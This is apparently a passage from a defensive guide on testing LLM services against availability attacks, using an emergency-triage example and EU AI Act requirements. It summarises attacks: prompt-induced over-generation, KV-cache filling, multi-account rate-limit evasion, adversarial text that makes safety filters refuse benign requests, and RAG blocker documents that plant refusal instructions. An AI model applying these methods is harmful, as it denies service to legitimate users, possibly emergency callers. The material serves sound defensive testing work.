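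Zhang and colleagues did not test PD3F against an attacker who adapts to it. PD3F scores a request only after it has finished, and new users start with the full score, so the first long answer from every account runs without restriction. Users who stay inactive slowly regain their score. An attacker can therefore rotate among accounts or keep each answer just below the thresholds. Sivaroopan and colleagues criticise PD3F for its weakness against multiple accounts, and add that catching an attack from one user does not protect the service when another user sends the same prompt.

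### Spare capacity and fallback

Doubling the example server's capacity would raise the number of accounts the attacker needs from three to six, whereas the per-minute token quota raised it to thirty. Spare capacity is still valuable because it also absorbs surges and faults and gives the operator time to respond, but there is least of it when legitimate traffic peaks. Wang and colleagues replayed real traffic patterns and found that Fill and Squeeze cost the attacker 40% less in busy periods, because ordinary users had already filled part of the memory. If capacity grows automatically, an attack that would have slowed responses raises the operator's bill instead.

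A fallback keeps some service going when the other measures fail. The AI Act lists backup plans as one way to make high-risk systems robust, but a backup that shares the main system's login, queue or model supplier can fail with it. If the backup is a smaller model, an attacker who prefers to target it may deliberately trigger the switch. Falling back to human staff suits only services with few cases. At five minutes per case, 20 cases a second would occupy 6,000 people.

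### When a spending cap shuts the service off

An attack on cost aims to run up the victim's bill, and it can succeed even if every answer arrives on time. Suppose a company offers a free chatbot and pays a model provider $1.50 per million output tokens, the example price in Wang and colleagues' cost calculation. One account that gets ten 10,000-token answers a minute costs the company 15 cents a minute, or $216 a day.

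A hard cap of $50 a day limits the loss, but the attacker's single account reaches it in about five and a half hours. The chatbot then stays off for everyone until the next day, an outage of more than 18 hours. In the earlier example, the attacker needed three accounts to overload the server.

A limit on each customer's spending makes the cap harder for an attacker to reach. The quota of 60,000 output tokens an hour limits each account's cost to $2.16 a day, so the attacker needs 24 accounts to reach the cap. The company can also set an alert well below the cap and switch new or unverified users to a cheaper model before it turns anyone away.

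### Safety filters that refuse legitimate requests

Many services use a safety filter, often a separate language model, to block harmful requests. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) shows that an attacker can make such a filter block harmless requests. The attacker adds a short piece of text to the template that the victim's software wraps around every prompt, and the filter then classifies the whole request as unsafe.

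To get a victim's requests refused, an attacker needs a way to change what the victim sends, such as a flaw in the victim's software or a template the victim downloads and installs. An attacker who can only send prompts from their own account would get only their own requests refused.

An attacker with access to the internals of Llama Guard 3, an open safety filter, could make it block over 97% of legitimate requests by adding about 30 characters of text to the prompt. An attacker who could only query the filter got it to block about 85% by placing the text at the beginning or end of the prompt. GPT-4o was much less vulnerable. The same kind of attack made it block at most 15.5% of requests, and texts developed on Llama Guard 3 worked on only 0.7%. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, so an operator would have to test its current filter.

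The attacker can also tamper with a model's training. After fine-tuning on ten poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of legitimate requests and GPT-4o 2.3%.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao tried two existing defences, one of which makes random changes to the prompt. Both made the attack less successful but damaged the filter, which caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10% of safe ones when there was no attack. Protecting the templates from tampering has far smaller drawbacks. Operators should also monitor each customer's share of refusals, because a refusal takes so little computation that the server's load and response times would improve during such an attack.

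### Documents that make a system decline to answer

A retrieval system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, added a single "blocker" document to the collection to stop the system from answering a particular question. A company might do this to keep bad reviews out of automatic summaries. The blocker starts with the question, so the search finds it over 97% of the time. The rest of the text leads the model to reply that it lacks information or that an answer would be unsafe.

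The tests counted only questions that the system had answered before the attack. Across six open models, the optimised blocker documents stopped the system from answering between 28% and 73% of these questions, depending on the model, the documents and the search method. A document that simply contained an instruction to ignore everything else and refuse blocked up to 90% in some tests, but it works only if the model follows instructions it finds in documents. Because this document reads like normal text, a perplexity filter on new documents is a better defence against the optimised blockers than against the plain instruction.

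The attack works only if the attacker knows the exact wording of the question, which is realistic mainly where software asks fixed questions. No blocker appeared in the search results for any question other than its target, so the rest of the service was unaffected. Blockers developed against one of the six models stopped at most 19% of questions on another. Attacks developed directly against GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash stopped three, one and three questions out of ten, respectively, but ten questions are too few to give a reliable rate.

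Ordinary limits on request rates and document updates slow the attacker down. The search for one blocker took an average of 160 rounds with 32 new variants each, or about 5,100 queries. At a limit of ten requests a minute, those queries would take eight and a half hours. The attacker also has to get each variant into the collection before trying it, so a system that adds new versions of documents only once a day would make the search impractical.

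When a system declines to answer, an operator can look for a blocker document by repeating the question, leaving out a different retrieved document each time. With the five documents per question that Shafran and colleagues used, this takes up to five more runs of the model. An attacker could exploit the check by asking many questions that the system can't answer, so these extra runs should count toward the customer's token quota.

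## Designing and running an availability test

A test can support a claim about availability only if the claim is specific enough to turn out false. This form is specific enough:

> While legitimate users send L requests a second and an attacker has budget B, at least a share S of legitimate users get a correct answer, or the fallback, within D seconds. Once the attack stops, the service returns to that level within R seconds.

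Each part rules out an easy way to pass. A service tested at a tenth of its normal load has spare capacity that it won't have on a busy day. If the test set a deadline but didn't check the answers, a system that instantly returned a random label would pass. Without R, a supplier could ignore an outage that continued for an hour after the attack.

The supplier also has to decide whether S counts people or requests. Counting people makes sense for a chatbot, because a user whose second attempt succeeds has lost little. A triage system should count requests, because each emergency call needs its own answer.

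### Testing the whole system

A test of the model alone leaves out the login, the rate limit, any filter and the queue, so it can't show what users would experience. It is more useful after the whole system has failed, for finding out whether the gateway or the serving engine was responsible.

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* gives the same advice for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a model's instructions. Testers should send attacks through the system's API, so that the test includes the filters, and use the same versions and configuration as in production. For agents, the guide also recommends first checking that each protective measure works under normal conditions. Otherwise, testers could mistake a rate limit that was never switched on for one that failed under attack.

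Small differences in configuration can change the result. *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks* (Chandrasekar and Kramberger, 2026) reports a test that ran the same 1,000 requests at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The hardware generated 6,767 tokens a second at temperature 0 and 5,573 at 0.7. A tester who sets the temperature to 0 to make runs repeatable could therefore overstate capacity at 0.7 by 21%. The paper also recommends reporting the cache hit ratio, the share of prompt text that the server had already processed, because repeated prompts make a server look faster.

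### Legitimate traffic

Recorded requests are the best source of legitimate traffic. *Load Testing for Machine Learning Model Serving Systems at Scale* (Abdelfattah, Tirumalai and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Meta uses to estimate how much traffic a model can serve. Replaying recorded traffic instead of synthetic requests cut the error in those estimates from about 30% to 2–6%. The largest of the 14 models in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, and most of them ranked or recommended content, so the improvement may differ for a large language model.

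The timing of requests matters as well as their content. Many load tests generate arrivals independently at random, as in the simple queue formula. *ServeGen* (2025) found that real requests to language models often arrive in stronger bursts than this. *FineServe* (2026) adds that generated traffic can have realistic gaps between requests and still have too few arriving within the same few milliseconds. Replaying recorded arrival times avoids the need to choose a formula.

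The tester must also choose what the simulated users do when the service slows down. *LLMRunner* (2026) distinguishes open-loop tests, which send requests on schedule whatever happens, from closed-loop tests, in which each simulated user waits for an answer, pauses and sends the next request. Closed-loop tests are realistic for chatbot conversations, but they can hide an outage.

Suppose a service normally answers in one second, receives 20 requests a second for 500 seconds and freezes for 20 seconds in the middle. In an open-loop test, the 20 requests in progress when the freeze starts and the 380 sent during its first 19 seconds take longer than two seconds, so at least 4% of the 10,000 requests are late. A closed-loop test with 20 users who never pause produces the same traffic until the freeze, but while it lasts each user has only one request waiting. The test records 20 late requests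 out of about 9,600, or 0.2%.

This error is called coordinated omission. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends measuring delay from when a request should have been sent, even if the testing software sent it later, and credits this correction to Tene.

The testing software can also be the bottleneck. Chandrasekar and Kramberger connected several tools to a simulated server that answered almost instantly. When set to send 1,000 requests a second, vLLM's own benchmark tool sent 146. The tools that ran as a single process added between 8 milliseconds and 58 seconds of delay, which a tester would have blamed on the server. Testers can detect this problem by running their tool against a simulated server before the real test.

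### The attacker budget

The budget should list the number of accounts, the requests and tokens each may use, the money available, and any other access, such as the ability to place documents that the system will read. It should also cover preparation, because an attacker who has a week to search for effective prompts is stronger than one who copies last year's prompts from a paper.

The attacker's knowledge is the hardest part to specify. An outsider may know only the public documentation, while a former employee may know the model, the serving engine and its settings. Wang and colleagues call the attacker in Fill and Squeeze "black-box" because it sees nothing inside the victim's server, but they trained its method of estimating memory use on a matching server of their own. A budget that allows this attack should therefore include the hardware for a matching server.

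Testers can save time by giving the simulated attacker more information than a real one would have, such as the server's memory readings. If the service survives, it would also survive attackers who have the same resources and use the same methods but know less. If it fails, the tester has to find out whether an outsider without that information could have caused the same failure.

A fixed attack sends the same requests on the same schedule in every run, which makes it easy to repeat after a software update. An adaptive attack changes its requests based on how the service responds, and Wang and colleagues found that it can do several times as much damage. A good test includes both. For the adaptive attack, the tester should record the attack's rules and every request it sent, since no two runs will be identical.

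### Attack strength and harm

Most published attacks come with a measure of strength, such as the number of tokens they make a model write. Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, propose two such measures for comparing attacks. The first is the Over-Generation Factor (OGF):

OGF = new tokens generated / tokens in the model's context window

The context window is the amount of text a model is designed to handle at once. The second measure is the stall rate, the share of trials in which the model reaches the output limit without generating an end marker.

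Manu and colleagues trained a small model, RL-GOAL, to write short texts that keep another model generating. They ran it 1,000 times against each of four open models, with a limit of 16,384 new tokens. The table compares the results with those from the same set-up without the attack text.

| Model | OGF, normal → attack | Stall rate, normal → attack | Mean output in tokens, normal → attack |
|---|---|---|---|
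| Phi-3-mini | 0.66 → 2.70 | 2.3% → 46.0% | 2,687 → 11,061 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.36 → 2.04 | 0.2% → 28.7% | 1,477 → 8,342 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.82 → 1.52 | 1.8% → 0.3% | 1,671 → 3,113 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.09 → 0.50 | 0% → 0% | 369 → 2,055 |

Llama-2-13B-chat's output became 5.6 times as long under attack, the same factor as for Llama-2-7B, although Manu and colleagues describe it as the most resistant model. An operator who planned capacity around normal answers would face the same relative increase with either model. Pythia's stall rate fell under attack although its answers nearly doubled in length, so a low stall rate doesn't mean an attack has failed.

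Dividing by the context window also makes models hard to compare. Without an attack, Pythia generated fewer tokens than Phi-3-mini but had a higher OGF because its window is half the size. A model with a 128,000-token window that generated 11,061 tokens would have an OGF of only 0.09. Engines such as vLLM stop generating when the prompt and output together fill the configured window, so OGF normally can't exceed 1 on those engines.

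EOGen, a weaker attack in the same benchmark, shows why attacks need to be compared with simpler prompts. On DeepSeek-Coder, its average OGF was 0.49, while prompts of three to seven random words scored 0.50, although Manu and colleagues write that EOGen outperformed all the simpler prompts.

Each trial sent one request to a model that nobody else was using, so neither OGF nor the stall rate could measure harm to other users. On Llama-2-7B, the attack increased the average time for the attacker's own request from 40 to 289 seconds.

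*BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) uses a measure that is easier to compare across models, the cap-saturation rate, which is the share of answers that reach 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 tokens. The paper tests nine types of plain-language request on nine models, including GPT-5, with ordinary conversation prompts as a baseline. The rate also measures an attack's strength rather than the harm it causes, but it is inexpensive to run. A tester can use it to choose the most effective prompts for a particular model, or to check whether a safeguard shortens answers before running a full test with other users.

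The tester has to measure harm using only the legitimate requests, as Wang and colleagues did when they left the attacker's requests out of their delay calculations. The tester should label each request as legitimate or hostile in the testing software but hide the label from the system, which would not have it in a real attack.

Averaging attackers' requests with legitimate users' requests can make an attack look harmless. Chandrasekar and Kramberger recommend dividing each request's total time by the number of tokens in its answer, to make long and short requests comparable. Agrawal and colleagues object that this hides waiting time. Suppose two requests each wait ten seconds and then receive a token every 20 milliseconds. A legitimate user's 30-token answer takes 0.35 seconds per token, while an attacker's 10,000-token answer takes 0.02. Including the attacker's request in the average makes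 the service look better, although the legitimate user waited ten seconds. To test a claim that the service responds within a deadline, the tester should use each user's actual delay.

### Stress tests and fault injection under the AI Act

The AI Act prescribes no procedure for an availability test. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) aims to fill such gaps by matching the Act's requirements to verification methods. For the robustness part of Article 15, it lists stress testing and chaos engineering. Stress testing exposes a system to extreme loads or unusual cases to find where it fails. Chaos engineering deliberately introduces faults under controlled conditions in an environment that resembles production. For example, a tester might switch off a server during a load test.

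The mapping gives a provider a reason to include both methods in its test plan, but it doesn't specify a load, duration or acceptable result. A provider could also satisfy the mapping's wording even if its system collapsed, because an assessor only has to establish whether somebody exposed the system to extreme loads.

Buscemi and colleagues classify backup components and the handover to a human as "controls" rather than tests, meaning that an assessor checks them through documents and procedures. A provider could therefore document a human fallback without measuring whether the staff can keep up. Buscemi and colleagues present their mapping as a reference that others can adapt, so a provider can also test the fallback. The claim at the start of this section requires that test, because fallback answers count towards S only if they arrive in time.

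### An example: emergency-call triage

Suppose a supplier hosts a triage system for emergency-call centres. Each time a call-taker updates the notes on a call, a language model reads them and returns a priority with a one-line reason, about 30 tokens in all. Four hundred call-takers who each send three updates a minute produce 20 requests a second. The complete answer must arrive within two seconds. If it is late, a simple program on a separate machine assigns a provisional priority using fixed rules.

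The system has four model servers. They also draft incident reports after calls, so the service has to allow long answers. The published limits for each account are ten requests and 10,000 output tokens a minute. There are 400 legitimate accounts, and the attacker has another 50 and keeps each one within the limits.

| Condition | What the tester adds to the legitimate traffic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing |
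| Flood | The 50 accounts send short triage requests at their limit, 8.3 a second in total |
| Long outputs | The 50 accounts request long reports on a fixed schedule, up to 8,333 output tokens a second in total |
| Full memory | The 50 accounts adapt their requests to keep the KV cache nearly full |
| Loss of one server | No hostile requests; the tester switches off one of the four servers after 100 seconds |

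The legitimate answers total 600 tokens a second. The flood adds 250 tokens a second, while the long outputs can add 14 times the legitimate total without breaking any published limit. For the full-memory condition, the tester can adjust the requests based on the cache use that the engine reports. If the accounts can't fill the cache within their limits, the tester should report how full it became instead of raising the limits.

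Each run lasts 500 seconds and contains 10,000 legitimate requests. A much shorter run could miss a slight overload, because when capacity falls 1% short of demand, the wait takes about 200 seconds to grow by two seconds.

The tester repeats each condition ten times, giving 100,000 legitimate requests per condition. One run with 100,000 requests would be weaker evidence, because requests in the same run share a queue and tend to be late together. The first run of every condition should use the same set of recorded calls, the second run another set, and so on, so that differences between conditions don't come from different calls. Restarting the servers between runs clears leftover work, and running the conditions in random order helps keep a slow afternoon from affecting only one condition.

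The five conditions do not cover every combination, such as a server failing during a flood. Suppose the four servers can together handle 33.3 triage requests a second, and three can handle 25. Four servers can handle the flood, which brings the total to 28.3 requests a second, and three can handle the 20 legitimate requests. But if a server fails during the flood, the remaining three receive 28.3 requests a second and can complete only 25. Within about 15 seconds, the queue alone adds two seconds to every answer. A supplier who wants to claim that the service can handle both at once needs to test that combination as a sixth condition.

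### What to record

The testing software should assign each of the 10,000 legitimate requests to exactly one outcome:

- a correct answer from the model within two seconds
- an answer from the fallback within two seconds
- a wrong answer from the model within two seconds
- an answer after two seconds
- no answer, including refusals and errors

The tester needs recorded calls with priorities agreed on by clinicians to judge whether the model's answers are correct. The fallback's answers should be checked the same way but scored separately, because simple rules may miss urgent cases that the model would catch. The software must also start the fallback early enough for it to answer within the two-second limit.

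If the client retries, all its attempts count as one request, and the two-second deadline runs from the time the first attempt was scheduled. The tester should record when the first and last tokens arrive, as well as the outcome. Wang and colleagues measured 35 milliseconds per token before their attack on Qwen3-8B and 194 milliseconds during it. At the first speed, a 30-token answer would finish about one second after its first token. At the second, it would take 5.6 seconds and miss the deadline even if it began immediately.

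The log should record the account, time, tokens used, cost and any refusal for each hostile request, so that testers can check whether the attacker used the whole budget. If a faulty script sent only half the planned requests, the service survived a weaker attack than the claim describes.

The tester should record each server's queue length, number of running requests, cache use, evictions, processor load, ordinary memory use and restarts at least once a second, to find out which limit a failing service reached first. The record should also include the software versions, settings and cache hit ratio.

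The legitimate and hostile traffic should come from separate machines. In Chandrasekar and Kramberger's tests, a single-process tool on a small cloud machine reached its limit at 38.6 requests a second with 200-token answers, or about 7,700 output tokens a second. The long-output condition can exceed that token rate with far fewer requests. If one such machine handled all the traffic, the attacker's tokens would delay when it recorded legitimate answers, and the tester would report harm that no user would have experienced.

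### Measuring recovery

Retries can keep a service overloaded after an attack stops, a problem that *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes as a metastable failure. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) simulates one surge in demand from which the system recovers and another that starts self-sustaining congestion. A tester who stops all traffic when the attack ends cannot tell these cases apart, because an idle server will eventually clear any queue.

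In the triage test, the hostile accounts stop after 500 seconds, but legitimate traffic continues at 20 requests a second for another ten minutes. The tester divides this time into ten-second windows of 200 requests and calculates the share in each that got a correct answer or the fallback in time. Recovery time runs from the end of the attack to the start of the first three consecutive windows that reach S. Requiring three prevents a single good window from counting as recovery. Abdelfattah and colleagues use a similar rule, with three healthy windows to confirm a recovery and two bad ones to confirm a decline.

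The measurement starts when the tester switches off a server, because this fault has no natural end. The tester must decide beforehand whether a replacement server may start during the run. If the service does not recover within the ten minutes, the result is "more than 600 seconds". Recording it as 600, or leaving it out of the average, would make recovery look faster than it was.

Each run takes about 23 minutes, including five minutes of warm-up that the tester excludes from the results. The 50 runs take a little over 19 hours, plus time for restarts.

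### Running the test safely

The tester should attack an isolated copy of the system, with its own servers, accounts, databases and login service, so that testing the triage system doesn't delay real emergency calls. The copy should contain anonymised or invented call notes and must not be able to dispatch an ambulance or alert a hospital. The tester should also block any outgoing connections the test doesn't need, in case someone forgot to remove a link to production.

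A copy on rented hardware still shares networks and perhaps machines with other customers, so the supplier needs written permission from the hosting provider covering the dates, source addresses and maximum traffic. If the system sends prompts to another company's model, that company must also agree and should provide separate capacity. If the company refuses, the tester can replace the model with a simulator that imitates its delays, but the test won't measure how the real model behaves under attack.

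Spending limits for the test should cover both tokens and servers that start automatically. At the example price of $1.50 per million output tokens, the hostile output from the ten long-output runs would cost at most about $63. A bill of several hundred dollars for those tokens would indicate a fault, such as a script that failed to stop. The test's limit should be separate from any spending cap in the system, because that cap is one of the protections being tested.

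Everyone involved should agree on a stop rule before the first run. Reasons to stop include hostile traffic outside the test copy, slower responses in production, spending above the limit, a complaint from the hosting provider, or loss of contact with the person in charge. Slow answers in the test copy are not a reason to stop, because the test is meant to find them. The stop switch must cut off the load generators directly and not depend on the overloaded system. If a run stops early, the report should still include it, with the reason and the results up to that point.

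### What an isolated copy cannot reproduce

Size is the most obvious difference. If the copy has two servers where production has four, switching one off removes half the capacity instead of a quarter. Halving the traffic and the number of hostile accounts doesn't correct for this. A full-size copy solves the problem but may be too expensive for a large service.

Other customers' workloads are harder to reproduce in a test environment. Abdelfattah and colleagues used dedicated hardware where they could because other programs on the same machines affected their measurements, and they list this sharing as one source of error in their capacity estimates. A provider's network equipment and automatic flood protection may also behave differently in production, where they handle traffic from thousands of real addresses. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to report the threats they did not test, and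 a packet flood against the production network belongs on that list.

The copy also can't show whether the hosting provider would have spare GPUs during a real attack, when its other customers might need them too.

Recorded traffic does not capture how people react when the system fails. Callers who get no help hang up and dial again, and call-takers may press a button repeatedly when a priority fails to appear. Staff who have to assess calls themselves may work more slowly after an hour than in the first five minutes. A separate exercise with real call-takers can measure some of these effects without hostile traffic.

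The supplier can at least check the copy against production by comparing their response times under the same ordinary load. Abdelfattah and colleagues compared capacity in a similar way, using the traffic each model handled in the week after its launch. If production is slower than the copy under that load, it has less spare capacity than the test assumed, and a weaker attack could make it miss the deadline.

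## Setting pass criteria and judging the evidence

A service passes an availability test if at least a share S of requests meets the deadline D and the service recovers within time R. A supplier that runs the test before setting these values can choose ones its system already meets. For example, if 97% of answers arrive on time, the supplier can set S at 96% and pass, regardless of how the delays affect callers.

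Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose (European Commission, *Article 9*), so they must set pass criteria before testing. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), is less strict in its non-binding guide to robustness. It tells providers to document targets such as requests per hour before they design performance tests, but elsewhere accepts that developers may settle a threshold during development. Leaving the threshold open is reasonable while engineers are still tuning the system, but not for the test that supports the final claim.

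### From harm to a threshold

Suppose an emergency-call centre wants to decide within 60 seconds whether to send an ambulance. Call-takers need 54 seconds to ask their questions and type their notes, and they wait for a new priority after each of three updates. That leaves six seconds for three answers:

deadline = (time allowed for the decision − time people need) / number of answers they wait for

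The result is two seconds, whether the model normally takes half a second or three.

The required share depends on how many urgent calls a failure would affect:

largest acceptable share of failures = N / (λ × T × u × m)

Here N is the number of urgent calls the centre will accept missing in one attack, λ is the number of legitimate requests per second, and T is the total length of the attack and recovery in seconds. u is the share of requests that report an urgent change, and m is the share of those that staff miss when the model's answer doesn't come in time.

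For example, suppose a system receives 20 requests a second during an hour of disruption, one request in 100 contains an urgent change, and N is 1. If staff miss every urgent change that gets no answer, at most 0.14% of requests may go unanswered. If the fallback's simple rules miss one urgent change in ten, at most 1.4% of requests may go to the fallback. Rounded to the stricter side, these limits require the model to answer at least 99% of requests on time, and the model and fallback together to answer at least 99.9%.

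These inputs are invented. A real provider would estimate u and m from call records with clinicians' help, and somebody has to take responsibility for N. Article 9(5) requires only that the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable", but it also requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, so a provider that could easily reach 99.99% should not stop at 99.9%.

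The same reasoning gives a very different result for a system that ranks employees for promotion, one of AESIA's examples. The supplier measures processing speed because a late score could lower someone's place in the ranking. The deadline is when the employer finalises the ranking, perhaps the next morning. Delivering 99.9% of scores by then would not be enough if the employer went ahead without the rest, since the people left out would bear all the harm. The employer can avoid that harm by waiting until every score is ready, which an ambulance service can't do.

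### Whether a standard could supply the numbers

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can assess this without first specifying which aspect of performance must stay stable, and under which disturbances. They compare two neural networks. Researchers tested one, which looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides, on deliberately manipulated images. They trained the other, which looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays, on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Passing one of these tests would be no evidence that a network could pass the other.

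The argument holds for availability, but its definitions need to change. Tamponi and colleagues define performance as predictive ability, measured by accuracy and similar metrics, and disturbances as changes to the input. But a correct answer that arrives four minutes late doesn't lower accuracy, and a flood of requests can consist entirely of normal inputs. For availability, the share of requests answered correctly within the deadline has to stay stable, and the disturbances have to include extra load and lost servers.

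They also name the use case, the data and the model as the factors that determine the right test. For availability, the right test also depends on the system that serves the model. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the same attack on the same model delayed users far longer when it was served with SGLang than with vLLM, a difference an assessor could not have predicted from the use case, data and model alone.

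A claim of robust availability has to state the load, because close to full load a 10% rise in arrivals can make a queue's mean response time ten times as long. No queue near full load fits the common intuition that, in a robust system, small changes in input should cause only small changes in output. Tamponi and colleagues consider this intuition too abstract to use.

Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards, more detailed standards for each domain, and a repository of test methods that providers can add to. A standard for emergency calls could set the deadline and the way to count missed urgent cases, so that competing suppliers don't each choose their own. But it could hardly set the load or the number of hostile accounts for every service.

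They doubt that general standards alone can be specific enough. This objection is weaker for availability than for accuracy, because an availability claim takes the same form for ambulances as for promotions and only the numbers differ. A general standard could require every provider to derive those numbers from the harm that lost availability would cause, perhaps under the heading for acceptance criteria in prEN 18282. The repository would be valuable because attacks go out of date quickly. It should contain methods of finding attack prompts more than the prompts themselves, since ThinkTrap's prompts often failed on models other than the one they were made for.

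### Judging one run of the triage test

Suppose that in one run of the triage test under the long-output condition, the model answers 9,700 of the 10,000 legitimate requests correctly within two seconds. The fallback answers another 250 in time, and the remaining 50 get no answer in time from either.

| Measure | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answered on time by the model | 99% (9,900 requests) | 97.0% (9,700) |
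| Answered on time by the model or the fallback | 99.9% (9,990 requests) | 99.5% (9,950) |

The service fails both requirements. The fallback is part of the problem, because it worked only 250 of the 300 times it was needed. If it had worked 290 times, the service would have met the second requirement even with the model at 97%. The supplier should look for a shared cause of failure, such as a network connection or login service that both systems use.

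If these rates continued for an hour, 360 requests would get no answer and 1,800 would get an answer from the fallback. Under the assumptions used to set the thresholds, staff would miss about 3.6 urgent calls because there was no answer and 1.8 because the fallback's rules were wrong. The centre had accepted at most one missed call of each kind.

The timing of the 50 lost requests also matters. At 20 requests a second, they could be a complete outage of two and a half seconds or one lost request every ten seconds throughout the run. A crash and restart could explain the outage, whereas a server that is always short of capacity is more likely to cause the scattered losses.

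The supplier can turn this failure into a pass by changing what it counts. Suppose the attacker also sends 90,000 requests without a valid login, and the gateway rejects them all at once. If the supplier counts each rejection as a request handled on time, the first result becomes

(9,700 + 90,000) / (10,000 + 90,000) = 99.7%

The second percentage becomes 99.95%, so the service now passes both requirements, although no more callers got an answer. The score would keep improving as the attacker sent more requests. Rejecting those requests was right, but the rejections should be counted separately. A reviewer can catch the error by comparing the total used to calculate the percentage with the number of legitimate requests in the test plan.

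### How much a clean result proves

Averages can also hide the failure. If the model took 0.8 seconds for the 9,700 requests and would have taken 20 seconds for the other 300, its mean response time would be 1.4 seconds, well within the deadline. The 95th percentile would be 0.8 seconds, but the 99th (P99) would be 20 seconds and would reveal the problem. Even P99 can't confirm that the system meets a 99.9% requirement, because in a run of this size that depends on the slowest ten requests.

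The margin of error has to be calculated from the variation between runs, because requests in the same run tend to be late together. Suppose a tester sends 100,000 requests, split equally across ten runs. In nine runs the model answers 99.8% of requests on time, and in the tenth only 90%, for an overall figure of 98.8%. Treating every request as independent would give a margin of error of 0.07 percentage points, but calculating it from the ten runs gives 2.2 points. That puts the upper end of the range above 100%, a sign that the usual formula doesn't suit results with one extreme value. The tester can avoid the formula by applying the thresholds to each run and reporting that nine out of ten passed.

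When every run passes, the failure rate could still be above zero. If each run has a probability p of failing, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that 95% confidence leaves open is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Clean runs, with no failures | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence | Testing time at 23 minutes a run |
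|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 4 hours |
| 59 | 5% | 23 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 5 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 48 days |

Ten clean runs of the long-output condition would therefore not rule out a service that fails in one such attack out of four. They are still worth doing, because a service that failed half the time would have less than a one in a thousand chance of passing all ten. If one of the ten runs fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 26% to 39%. A supplier that can't spend five days on each condition should give the number of runs next to the result.

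These percentages apply only to repetitions of the same test. Three hundred clean runs against attackers who request long reports provide no evidence about a malformed request that crashes the server, or about the combination of valid requests that Zhao and colleagues used to stop SGLang. No finite test can rule out every such input. A test can support claims only about the attacks, load, attacker budget and software versions tested. For anything else, the supplier needs other evidence, such as a code review or a hard limit that applies to every input.

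### Other false passes

| What went wrong | Sign in the evidence |
|---|---|
| The attack prompts were made for an older model | Hostile answers are hardly longer than ordinary ones |
| Repeated prompts let the server reuse earlier work (a warm cache) | The cache hit ratio is well above the one in production, or the first run is slower than the rest |
| The test allowed unlimited automatic scaling | More servers are running at the end than at the start |
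| The system gave fast but wrong answers | The report has no accuracy figure for the attack, or the mix of answers changes |
| The test had no recovery phase | The record stops when the attack stops, with requests still in the queue |
| The supplier repeated failed runs until one passed | Run numbers are missing, or there are more logs than reports |

To find out whether an attack is outdated, the tester can switch off the protective measures in the test copy and run the attack again. If legitimate users still notice nothing, the attack was too weak to test those measures. The service may have a lot of spare capacity, in which case the supplier should attribute its resilience to that capacity rather than to the protective measures.

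The tester should vary the hostile requests as much as a real attacker would, and the legitimate requests as much as real callers do, so that the cache hit ratio is realistic.

A test can legitimately use automatic scaling, which AESIA includes among the redundancy measures in another example, a system that helps police detect false reports. But if the test starts with four servers and ends with twelve, the result applies to a twelve-server service. The buyer needs to know whether production has the same upper limit, how quickly new servers start and who pays for them.

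An overloaded triage system might give every call the same middle priority, which timing data alone would not reveal. However, a model that is right only 95% of the time under light load cannot meet a requirement to answer 99% of requests correctly. For such a model, the provider should apply the 99% threshold to timeliness alone and separately require that accuracy under attack stay at the level declared in the instructions for use.

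A supplier that keeps repeating failed runs is likely to get a pass. A service that passes 70% of the time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

### What to record

The AI Act requires two documents that should contain these results. The first is the technical documentation, which is for authorities and the notified bodies that assess some systems. Providers must draw it up before they market the system and keep it up to date, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, as may small mid-caps since the 2026 amendment. The second is the instructions for use, which go to the deployer, in this case the emergency-call centre.

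The table applies the required contents, listed on the European Commission's *Annex IV* and European Commission's *Article 13* pages, to the triage system.

| Subject | Technical documentation | Instructions for use |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | How the provider derived them, and why the metrics suit the purpose | The deadline, and what staff should do after it passes |
| Test conditions | Recorded traffic, attacker budget, log of hostile requests | The normal load, and the kinds of attack in the test |
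| Results | Logs and reports of every run | Shares answered on time by the model and by the fallback |
| System | Software versions, settings, hardware, limit on scaling | Equipment the centre must supply, and maintenance it must do |
| Planned changes | What will change, and how the system will stay compliant | The changes, and their effect on performance |

Annex IV requires "all test reports", dated and signed by the people responsible. A provider that files only the successful runs doesn't comply. The provider must also explain trade-offs, such as a cap on report length that protects triage but restricts staff who write reports. If it has not applied a harmonised standard, it must describe its own solutions in detail.

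A deployer needs to know how strong an attack the service withstood, but if the instructions give the figure as 50 accounts, an attacker who reads them will try 100. Article 13 does not require a description of the attack itself, so the provider can give the load, the type of attack and the results in the instructions, and keep the prompts and exact account numbers in the technical documentation. A deployer that needs the full attack budget can ask for it under a confidentiality agreement.

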